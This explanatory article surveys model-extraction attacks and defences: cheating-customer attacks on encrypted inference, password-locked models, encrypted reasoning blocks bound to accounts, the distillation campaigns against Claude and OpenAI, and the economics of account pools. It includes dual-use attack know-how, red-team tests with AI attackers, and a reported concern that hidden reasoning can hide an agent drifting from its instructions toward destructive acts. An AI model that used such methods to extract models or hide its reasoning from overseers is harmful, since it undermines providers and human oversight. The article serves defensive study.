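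Encrypted inference can even help someone extract a model. A customer who sends a hundred thousand mathematics questions through an ordinary API risks a ban if the provider notices the pattern. With homomorphic encryption, the provider sees the account, the number of requests and the length of each prompt, but not what the prompts are about. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference may complicate monitoring and the prevention of abuse. They suggest access control, rate limits and checks on outputs at the points where the system reveals them. Access control and rate limits still work on encrypted queries, but the provider can't check outputs that only the customer can decrypt.

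Confidential computing allows more monitoring because the protected software can read the queries. A provider could include a filter that reports only suspicious ones, and customers could use attestation to check that the software contains the filter they agreed to and does not secretly copy their prompts.

For now, homomorphic encryption is too slow to be attractive for extraction. At 100 tokens per answer and 100 seconds per token, one GPU would need about 127 years to generate the roughly 400,000 answers in the Xiaomi campaign. The two-server method would be fast enough for smaller campaigns, but Ma and colleagues generally assume that the weights are public, which makes extraction unnecessary.

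### Customers who cheat the protocol

Some encrypted systems reveal more to someone trying to extract the model than an ordinary API would. Many protocols assume that both sides are "semi-honest", meaning they follow the rules but study everything they receive. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed how much a customer could learn by breaking the rules.

Their attack targets protocols in which the customer and the provider hold shares of every intermediate value. A neural network alternates linear layers with non-linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These zeros normally make extraction much harder, because they erase information about the layer before. A cheating customer can prevent this:

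```
true value before ReLU            -5
normal result                      0

customer adds 100 to its share    95
result of ReLU                    95
customer subtracts 100            -5
```

The provider sees only its own share, which looks normal. The customer can repeat the trick throughout the network to reduce the network to a set of linear equations, then solve them for the weights. The attack needed between 22 and 312 times fewer queries than the best attack through an ordinary API.

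Lehmkuhl and colleagues designed a protocol, also called Muse, to stop this. The provider attaches an authentication code to each of the customer's shares, much as an HMAC protects a signed request. If the customer changes a share, the code no longer matches, and the customer doesn't receive the secret values needed for the next step.

This makes answering a query 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than with an equivalent protocol that trusts the customer. Most of the extra work happens before the query arrives. In the slides for their *MUSE* conference talk, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that this phase requires about 20 times as much communication as in Delphi, the protocol they started from.

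Later protocols kept the authentication codes but made them more efficient. *SIMC*, by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, reused secret values that the non-linear steps already produce, which cut communication by a factor of more than 28, according to *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026). *SIMC 2.0* (2022) then made the linear layers up to 17 times faster. *CRISP* checks the customer's honesty and computes the linear layer in a single encrypted operation, and reduces communication by up to 94% compared with *SIMC*.

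Fang and colleagues also found a possible security flaw in SIMC. If a developer combines it with certain shortcuts that reuse encrypted circuits, the customer may learn the inputs and outputs of each non-linear step. In an experiment, the researchers used such values to recover the weights of one layer almost exactly. The risk comes from adding these shortcuts to speed up the original protocol, which doesn't require them.

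In another attack, *SEEK* (2022), a customer also shifts intermediate values, but learns about the weights by watching whether the final answer changes. The attack works on protocols that use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and multi-party computation for the rest.

Efforts to save time have created a different weakness in some language model protocols. These protocols reveal the intermediate values to the customer, whose computer then does the non-linear steps without encryption. To protect the weights, the provider shuffles the values first. A list of 100 values has about 10^158 possible orders, so guessing the right one is infeasible.

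Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, found that the customer doesn't need to guess. Rounding in these protocols is slightly random, so nearly identical values can come back in a different order each time:

```
first query      0.31   -1.20    0.87
second query     0.88    0.30   -1.21
```

The customer matches each number with its nearest neighbour, pairing 0.31 with 0.30, -1.20 with -1.21 and 0.87 with 0.88. With enough matched lists, the customer can solve for the weights. The recovered weights are in a shuffled order, but the copied layers still compute the same results. For GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, another small model, the queries cost about $1. Unlike the attack on Muse's predecessors, this one works even if the customer follows the protocol.

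A protocol that withstands all these attacks only brings the extractor back to the position of an ordinary API customer.

### Models that need a secret key in the input

Instead of encrypting the weights, a developer can train a model to work properly only for inputs that contain a secret. An early example is AuthNet (Cai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), designed to make an image classifier useless to someone who has stolen its files.

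They first train a normal classifier and split its layers into a head and a tail. In the last layer of the head, they choose some neurons that ordinary images barely activate; 5% of the layer can be enough. They then calculate a key that activates these neurons. The key consists of a mask and an offset. The system multiplies the image by the mask and adds the offset. Finally, they retrain the tail to classify images correctly if they carry the key and badly if they don't.

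In tests on six types of network, accuracy without the key fell to 22% on average. With the key, it was only 1.2 percentage points lower than in the original models. The lock adds no layers, so a thief has no authentication layer to delete.

AuthNet only works if the thief doesn't have the key. If a provider stores the key on the same server as the weights, one break-in can expose both. Replacing a leaked key would also require retraining part of the model, whereas a provider can revoke an API key in seconds.

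Cai and colleagues list extraction among the attacks that AuthNet resists. This resistance depends on keeping correct answers from the attacker, but permitted API customers receive them as part of the service. If the provider's server adds the key to each permitted image, a customer can save the original images with the correct labels. A copy trained on these pairs doesn't need the key.

Researchers have since built similar locks into language models for a different purpose, to test whether developers could uncover abilities that a model doesn't normally show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the locked abilities back without the password. Someone who stole the weights of such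 a model could try the same, using a few correct answers bought through the API.

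## Encrypted reasoning tied to one account and conversation

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they reply. A provider can hide these steps from the customer, but not the reply, which the customer is paying to read. If a visitor asks the furniture shop's assistant whether a table will fit through a narrow door, the model might write out a comparison of the two widths, the option of turning the table on its side, and the fact that the legs come off. The visitor would see only the reply, "Yes, if you unscrew the legs."

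### What the reasoning is worth to a copier

A model trained only on final answers has to learn how to reach them without the full reasoning, which includes many steps that never appear in the answers.

To test how much this matters, Anthropic trained one model on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the first solved 80.4% of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the second solved 71.8%, a difference of 43 tasks.

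OpenAI ran a similar experiment with two copies of one student model. Both learned from a stronger model's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity, then went through a short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) gives the scores on two cybersecurity tests:

| Test | Reasoning allowed in the test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
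| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | About 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | About 520,000 tokens | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | About 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on full reasoning helped when the student model could think at length, but on ExploitBench the student trained on summaries did better when thinking was kept short. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods, which seems necessary before anyone relies on the size of the gap. Both companies' experiments compare full reasoning with summaries, so they don't measure how much a student learns from summaries, which customers can still collect.

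According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, customers using the Claude 4 models get a summary of the reasoning, with slightly more detail in the first few lines. With some Claude models, the visible text can be empty. Customers pay for the full reasoning either way.

### Why the customer stores something it can't read

Many model APIs keep no memory between requests. The shop's program sends the whole conversation each time, so any of the provider's servers can handle the next turn, and the provider doesn't have to store conversations that may never continue. This also suits customers who don't want the provider to keep their data.

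The reasoning is part of the conversation, but the customer isn't supposed to read it. The API therefore encrypts it with a key that only the provider has and returns it as a thinking block. The shop's program saves the block and sends it back with the next request, and the server decrypts it for the model. On Amazon Bedrock, the encrypted reasoning is stored in a field called "signature". According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the API also uses this field to check that Claude produced the block.

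Earlier reasoning matters most when the model uses tools. Suppose the assistant works out that only two of the shop's tables would fit through the door, and requests stock figures for both. The model's turn ends there, because the shop's program has to look up the figures and send them in a new request. Without the thinking block, the model would have to work out again which tables fit, or might recommend one that is in stock but too wide. AWS requires customers to return the blocks when they use tools, but otherwise lets them leave out earlier blocks.

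Strong encryption isn't enough to keep reasoning hidden, because the server has to decrypt the reasoning block for the same model that answers the customer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* acknowledges that attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 2026 without breaking the encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic have since restricted where a block can be used.

### Encryption that also checks the context

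Authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD) hides a message and reveals whether someone has altered it or moved it somewhere else, which ordinary encryption doesn't necessarily do. It takes a secret key, a number used only once (a nonce), the message and some associated data, which is context that the receiver must confirm but that doesn't need to be secret. It produces the encrypted message (ciphertext) and a tag, a short value calculated from the ciphertext and the associated data. To decrypt, the receiver recalculates the tag from the context it sees. If the result differs from the stored tag, the receiver refuses to release any of the message.

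A toy version shows how this could tie a thinking block to an account and a conversation. Suppose the shop's account number is 42, the hash of the conversation before the block is 17, and the reasoning is the single number 65. From its key and the nonce, the server derives three secret numbers, 88, 7 and 20:

```
ciphertext    65 + 88 = 153, keeps 53     (last two digits)

tag           42 × 7³ + 17 × 7² + 53 × 7 + 20
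              = 14,406 + 833 + 371 + 20
              = 15,630, keeps 76          (remainder after 101)
```

The shop receives the nonce, the ciphertext 53 and the tag 76. When the block comes back, the server identifies the account from the API key, hashes the earlier conversation again and recalculates the tag:

```
                           account   hash   new tag   old tag
nothing has changed        42        17     76        76       decrypt
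another account sends it   43        17     15        76       refuse
someone edits a message    42        80     32        76       refuse
```

In the first case, the server subtracts 88 from 53, which gives -35, or 65 if only the last two digits count. In the other two, the server stops before the subtraction. An attacker can't calculate a matching tag without the secret numbers. A random guess has a 1 in 101 chance of succeeding here, but real tags are usually 128 bits long, which allows about 3 × 10^38 values.

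The server has to determine the associated data itself. If it accepted an account number the caller supplied with the block, anyone could claim to be account 42. The protection therefore depends on the API's ordinary authentication, and the server would still treat a thief who uses the shop's API key as account 42.

The hash covers only what came before the block, so the shop can add messages at the end of the conversation without changing the hash. If the shop edits the opening message, every later block fails.

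OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published their exact constructions. Anthropic's must be more flexible than this one, because it lets linked accounts read each other's blocks. The associated data could be a number that all the linked accounts share. Or the server could encrypt the account number together with the reasoning and check it after decryption, which would look the same to customers.

### Anthropic's rules for thinking blocks

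Anthropic calls its version preserved thinking. According to its help page, *Preserved thinking*, the API checks whether the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and all the messages before a reasoning block are the same as when Claude produced it. If they aren't, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the API drop the affected blocks instead, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.

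Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, lists two more restrictions. A model can read blocks from only some other models, and blocks from certain models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. These mismatches never cause an error.

| What the shop's program does | What happens to the block |
| --- | --- |
| Adds a message at the end | Claude can use it |
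| Changes the system prompt, the tools or a message before the block | Error, or the API drops the block if the developer has chosen that |
| Switches to a model that can't read the block | The API drops it for that request |
| Sends it from an unlinked account, if the block's model ties blocks to accounts | The API drops it |
| Sends a block from another account that is no longer in good standing | The API may drop it |

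When the API drops a reasoning block, it doesn't delete the shop's copy. If the program switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the API leaves out Fable's reasoning because Opus 5.5 can't read it. If the program later switches back and has kept the full history, Fable 5.1 can use the reasoning again. Dropping a block also doesn't count as an edit to the conversation, so it doesn't invalidate the other blocks.

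Anthropic introduced the conversation check in stages. For most of the models, it applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new accounts.

| Model | Conversation check, newer accounts | Conversation check, older accounts | Blocks tied to the account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
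| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

Because of the cut-off, established customers did not have to change their software suddenly. However, a distiller with an older account, or a key stolen from one, is exempt from the conversation check on four of these models. Anthropic closed this gap only on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

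An "account" here means the customer's organisation on Anthropic's own API, an AWS account on Bedrock, and a Google Cloud project on Google's version of the service. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation on one of these platforms. If a customer used Sonnet 5.5 through Anthropic's API and switched to Bedrock during an outage, it would probably lose the earlier reasoning, but its conversations would continue.

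Anthropic gives two reasons for tying thinking blocks to accounts. The first is privacy, because a block may contain personal details that aren't visible in the transcript, and a developer who posts a failed conversation on a forum could share them by accident. The second is that it makes it harder for distillers to move saved transcripts to a new account after a ban, although they keep any visible answers they have already collected.

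### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI disclosed the campaign against its models on 30 September 2026. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company noticed the first activity on 1 July. It counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. At the peak, users averaged four prompts each over two days, far too few for an ordinary quota to catch. The prompts were attempts, so the count doesn't show how much reasoning the attackers obtained.

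OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw. In November, it added more protections with GPT-6.2 Astra. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API now discards the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse requests for its hidden reasoning and added classifiers, smaller models that check inputs and outputs for attempts to extract that reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents these as defences that reinforce one another.

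In OpenAI's tests, six AI models acted as attackers and adapted their tactics to what they saw. Their average success rate at recovering the reasoning behind an earlier question fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra's original defences to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For the reasoning behind the current question, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Binding a block to its conversation can do little to protect the current question's reasoning, because the customer hasn't sent it back yet. The new model or the other defences must therefore have caused most of the second drop, and may also have caused much of the first.

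Anthropic published its results on 12 October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports what it calls early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as measuring this in reasoning tokens extracted by distillers. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure would exclude any distillers it failed to detect.

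Several measures together produced this result. Besides preserved thinking and the limits on which models and accounts could read a block, Anthropic used a two-stage classifier that wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It also tightened usage limits on accounts that kept trying to extract reasoning and banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

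The effect of binding alone is therefore unknown. In October, binding didn't yet apply to older accounts, so it can't have protected all of Anthropic's traffic. Comparing new and old accounts on Opus 5.5 would help isolate this effect, since both have the classifier but only new accounts have the conversation check. The comparison would be imperfect, though, because distillers tend to use new accounts.

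A 90% reduction still leaves a tenth of the data. A distiller could try to make up the difference with ten times as many accounts, though that would cost more and give Anthropic more activity to notice. Distillers can also turn to a company with weaker protections. OpenAI told other developers about the flaw through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, because it believes their models have it too.

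### What honest developers pay

The conversation check fails after a developer's edit just as it does after an attacker's. The most common legitimate edit is probably compaction, in which a program replaces old messages with a short summary to save money or stay within the model's length limit. If the shop's program summarises the first fifty messages of a long conversation, every thinking block after them fails the check.

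If the developer has the API drop those blocks, Claude may have to repeat some of the reasoning, which can add a lot of output tokens. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap. Its lasting solutions, both in beta, are its own compaction, which summarises older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word, and a way to add or remove tools mid-conversation. OpenAI's compaction also preserves the reasoning after it. With GPT-6.2, even shortening an old tool result causes later reasoning to be lost, and OpenAI warns that answers may then be slower, more expensive and sometimes worse.

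Anthropic tells developers who delete sensitive data from a conversation's history to also remove every thinking block that came after it. If a visitor types a card number into a shop's chat, for example, the later reasoning might mention the number, and the shop can't read the encrypted blocks to check.

In return, developers get cheaper and faster requests when their programs only add to a conversation, because the API can more often reuse its earlier processing of the same text.

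The classifier adds a smaller cost. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, as long as that safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but a shop that sends 5,000 typical requests a day also pays for its wrongly blocked requests, which at that rate average fewer than five a day. Anthropic has also lost money by turning away paying distillers whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens. OpenAI's November figures, as 日本時事新聞 notes, don't include a false positive rate, so customers can't compare the two companies on this.

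O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for it, and because a company that runs an AI agent may need to read it to notice when the agent stops following instructions, before it does something destructive. This argument applies more to encrypting the reasoning than to binding it to an account and conversation, because customers couldn't read the blocks before the new rules either. Summaries meet part of the need, but they can leave out the step that would have revealed the problem.

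## Extraction by customers with valid accounts

If a customer copies a model through a valid account, the provider can only limit how many answers the account receives, charge more for them or close the account. Whether these measures are enough depends mostly on how many answers the customer needs to make the copy, which ranges from four for a tiny model to many millions for a large one.

### Four queries for a small model

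Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that copying a simple model can take few queries. One of their targets was logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability.

Suppose the furniture shop sells other shops access to such a model, which predicts whether a buyer will return an item. It has three features, each 0 or 1: whether the buyer ordered online, has bought before, and has to assemble the item. The attacker doesn't know the three weights or the constant b:

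```
total = w1 × online + w2 × repeat + w3 × assembly + b
p     = 1 / (1 + e^(-total)),   so   ln(p / (1 - p)) = total

query      probability p    ln(p / (1 - p))
0, 0, 0    0.2689           -1.0 = b
1, 0, 0    0.7311            1.0 = b + w1     so w1 = 2
0, 1, 0    0.1192           -2.0 = b + w2     so w2 = -1
0, 0, 1    0.3775           -0.5 = b + w3     so w3 = 0.5
```

Each answer gives one equation, so finding four unknown numbers takes four answers. A model with d features can therefore be extracted with d + 1 queries, as long as each query adds information that the others don't. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals barely protects the shop, since the attacker would then calculate weights of 1.99, -1.00 and 0.51 and a constant of -0.99.

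Tramèr and colleagues copied their two-class logistic regression models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. They also tried the attack on two commercial services of the time, Amazon Machine Learning and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They used only the ordinary interfaces and didn't try to bypass authentication. Every copy in their results table agreed with the original on all the inputs they tested.

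| Service | Type of model | Trained on | Queries | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 s |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 s |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit records | 1,150 | 631 s |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 s |

The larger Amazon attack took two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents. A limit of one query a minute would have extended it to about 25 hours, which would do little to deter an attacker.

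Extracting a decision tree requires a different method because the tree sorts inputs into groups instead of calculating a smooth probability. BigML returned a confidence score that often differed between groups, so the attacker could use it to identify an input's group. The attacker changed one feature at a time until the score changed, which revealed the value at which the tree split on that feature.

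A provider can withhold the scores and return only the predicted class. Without the scores, copying the simple logistic models exactly took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with them. Reaching 99% agreement with the original model took only 827.

Copying a larger model takes more queries. A neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries to copy almost perfectly, or five per parameter. At that rate, a language model with 8 billion parameters would take 40 billion queries. Attackers who target large models usually settle for an imitation that behaves similarly.

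### Later tests of commercial APIs

*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) tested that kind of imitation on services from Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The services identified emotions in photographs of faces or judged whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers sent each service ordinary photos or texts, trained a copy on the answers and measured fidelity, the share of new inputs on which the copy and the service agreed.

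The results for Microsoft's emotion service on one set of photos suggest why quotas are a weak defence:

| Queries | Fidelity |
| --- | --- |
| 256 | 69% |
| 1,024 | 77% |
| 4,096 | 81% |
| About 12,000 | 84% |

The earliest queries improve the copy the most. A quota that cut the attacker from 12,000 queries to about 1,000 would have made the copy only seven percentage points worse. The other services were harder to copy. With the same photos, the copy of Amazon's service matched its output only 64% of the time.

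The model an attacker starts from can matter more than the quota. Liang and colleagues copied Amazon's text service with 36% fidelity when they started from an untrained model, and with 84% fidelity when they started from the same model after its developers had trained it on ordinary text. A laboratory with a good language model of its own has a similar advantage.

Liang and colleagues also replaced the exact confidence scores with five broad levels. This lowered fidelity by an average of 1.7 points for Amazon and had mixed effects for Face++. They checked stored answers from 2020 to 2022 for signs that providers had improved their defences, but found no clear pattern. Microsoft's emotion service became easier to copy, probably because the company had updated the model.

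Each of these services picks one of three to eight possible answers, so the query counts don't apply to a language model that writes whole programs.

### The campaigns against Claude

Distillers of large models may collect millions of worked examples to copy abilities such as writing software or using tools. Anthropic disclosed the best-documented campaigns in February 2026 and in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

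In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese AI companies, of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In other prompts, DeepSeek requested politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its models to steer away from censored subjects.

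Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. MiniMax ran the largest of the three campaigns, and Anthropic noticed it before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The September disclosure covered seven companies, including the original three, and much larger numbers:

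| Company | Period | Exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
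| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request. It used the results to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. It reached Claude through two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

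According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek got many of their questions by secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers believing that Moonshot's Kimi model had written them, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi instead recorded conversations between customers and its own model, then replayed them to Claude later. Questions collected this way are useful because they cover what real customers want, and they look like legitimate traffic because those customers wrote them.

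Zhipu, which sells its GLM models abroad under the name Z.ai, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It also tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities, but Fable's safeguards led it to switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. SenseTime bought saved conversations. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that the service was meant to harvest users' exchanges.

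### Two totals for Alibaba

Anthropic first accused Alibaba on 10 June 2026, in a letter to US senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The September total of 151 million covers an overlapping period, May to July, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

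Both figures can be right if the campaign grew after the letter. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If those exchanges were spread evenly, about 23 million took place after 1 May, which leaves 128 million for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.3 million a day. That is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reported. Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba over the summer.

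The account numbers are harder to compare. eWeek reports almost 25,000 accounts for the June accusation, while Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports more than 25,000. In September, Anthropic gave the size of the first pool but not of the second.

### Replies and doubts

When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They instead quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Distillation is indeed common, but that doesn't answer the claim that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts. Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic accused three months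 later.

*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers the February accusations but includes no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. According to the article, the public reacted sceptically, mainly because Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it has no bearing on who ran the accounts.

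Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution because it describes its evidence without publishing the account records. Anthropic also found that some of the accounts Alibaba used were carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If several companies buy access from one proxy service, an investigator can easily attribute one company's queries to another.

Anthropic also had a political reason to publicise the campaigns. It was asking the US government for help, and existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

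On the other hand, Anthropic had several independent kinds of evidence. It compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans, and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. SenseTime used Claude to write the software for its distillation pipeline. Anthropic probably identified the right companies, but the totals are less certain. They also don't measure training data, because Moonshot forwarded some requests mainly to serve its customers, and other companies used Claude to grade or clean data they already had.

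### How many accounts a campaign needs

*OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control of how people use them, gives a theoretical limit on how many answers an owner can safely release:

```
N < c × (model complexity + log(1/δ)) / ε²
```

N is the number of answers the attacker receives, ε is the minimum error the owner wants the copy to have, δ is a probability that sets how strict the guarantee is, and c is a constant. An owner that only needs to prevent copies with an error below 1%, rather than 2%, can release four times as many answers. The formula doesn't give a usable quota for a language model, because nobody has a good value for c or for the model's complexity. But it does show that the provider has to limit the total number of answers an attacker receives across all accounts, which an ordinary per-account quota doesn't do.

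The attacker can make up the difference with more accounts:

```
accounts needed = queries wanted / queries allowed per account
total cost      = accounts × price of an account + usage fees
```

The February campaigns used 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges, an average of about 667 per account. If each account cost $30 to set up, the total would have been $720,000, or about 4.5 cents per exchange.

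The number of queries an account can be used to make is its daily quota multiplied by the number of days before it is banned. The table applies this to 16 million queries, assuming that every account uses its full quota.

| Daily quota | Days before a ban | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts at $5 each | Cost at $30 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 30 | 5,300 | $27,000 | $160,000 |
| 50 | 30 | 10,700 | $53,000 | $320,000 |
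| 100 | 7 | 22,900 | $114,000 | $686,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 160,000 | $800,000 | $4.8 million |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 million | $8 million | $48 million |

Halving either the quota or the time before a ban doubles the number of accounts needed for extraction. A lower quota also restricts honest customers, while a faster ban affects them only if the provider bans the wrong account.

Usage fees don't depend on the number of accounts. At 2 cents per exchange, 16 million exchanges cost $320,000, so the price of accounts can matter. If the exchanges were as long as the stolen calls that supplied Jet Night, which averaged almost $2 each, the fees would be almost $32 million and the price of accounts would hardly matter. An attacker who pays with stolen cards or shares fixed-price subscriptions avoids much of this expense, so the accounts may be their largest cost.

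### Why a quota can't separate copiers from customers

Anthropic's figures suggest that distillers often send fewer queries per account than honest customers, whereas a daily quota works best against accounts that send far more. The companies' rates in the table are averages calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Caller | Queries per account per day |
| --- | --- |
| The furniture shop | 5,000 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | About 860 |
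| Zhipu, over ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | About 6 |

The Moonshot figure comes from one network of 5,380 accounts, which relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A quota of 100 queries a day would not have affected the average account, but the furniture shop would have reached it early in the day.

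Under the same quota, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts at once to reach its peak, instead of the 3,500 it used. That would have been a serious inconvenience, but Anthropic had already found one proxy service running more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

Providers can instead start every customer on a low quota and raise it as the customer builds a history of ordinary use. The shop would have a slow first month but could then answer all its visitors. A distiller would have to keep thousands of accounts active for weeks before they became useful, or steal keys from established customers. The low starting quota would also hurt some honest customers, such as a new company whose product suddenly becomes popular.

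### What a ban costs

An attacker whose account is banned loses the price of the account and any answers they planned to get from it. If Anthropic bans one account from a pool of 5,000, the attacker loses $30 at the price assumed above. If it bans the whole pool at once, the attacker loses $150,000 and the time it takes to build another pool. This is why Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before it acts.

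Even a large ban may not last. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave biology researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Alibaba already had a second pool of accounts ready when it lost its first.

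How quickly a provider bans attacking accounts makes the biggest difference. If Anthropic banned every account two hours after its first attack query, each account would send about 71 queries at Alibaba's peak rate. At that rate, 151 million exchanges would take about 2.1 million accounts, which would cost $63 million at $30 each.

An attacker can respond by sending fewer queries from each account. Slower accounts are harder to notice and may last much longer, but the attacker needs more of them at once. At Moonshot's rate of six queries per account per day, Alibaba would have needed about half a million active accounts to match its peak. The provider can make this impractical without detecting every slow account, but it must make new accounts expensive or difficult to open in bulk.

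### What links accounts and what blurs the links

To ban a whole pool of accounts, the provider has to work out which accounts belong to it. It can compare details from sign-up, payment and use, but each similarity may have an innocent explanation.

| Shared sign | How an attacker can hide it | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment card | Use a separate virtual or stolen card for each account | One company pays for several teams |
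| Internet address | Use residential proxies, which send traffic through home connections | Staff work behind one office router |
| Disposable email addresses | Register with ordinary mail services | Customers want privacy |
| Timing | Add random delays | Many programs start on the hour |
| Similar prompts | Reword them or mix in other requests | Developers copied the same public template |

Several signs together are much stronger evidence than any one alone. DeepSeek's accounts in the February case had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which let Anthropic connect them. Anthropic thinks the company was dividing the work among accounts to get more answers, avoid interruptions and escape detection.

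Similar prompts can connect accounts that share nothing else. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such request is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, look like an attempt to build a training set.

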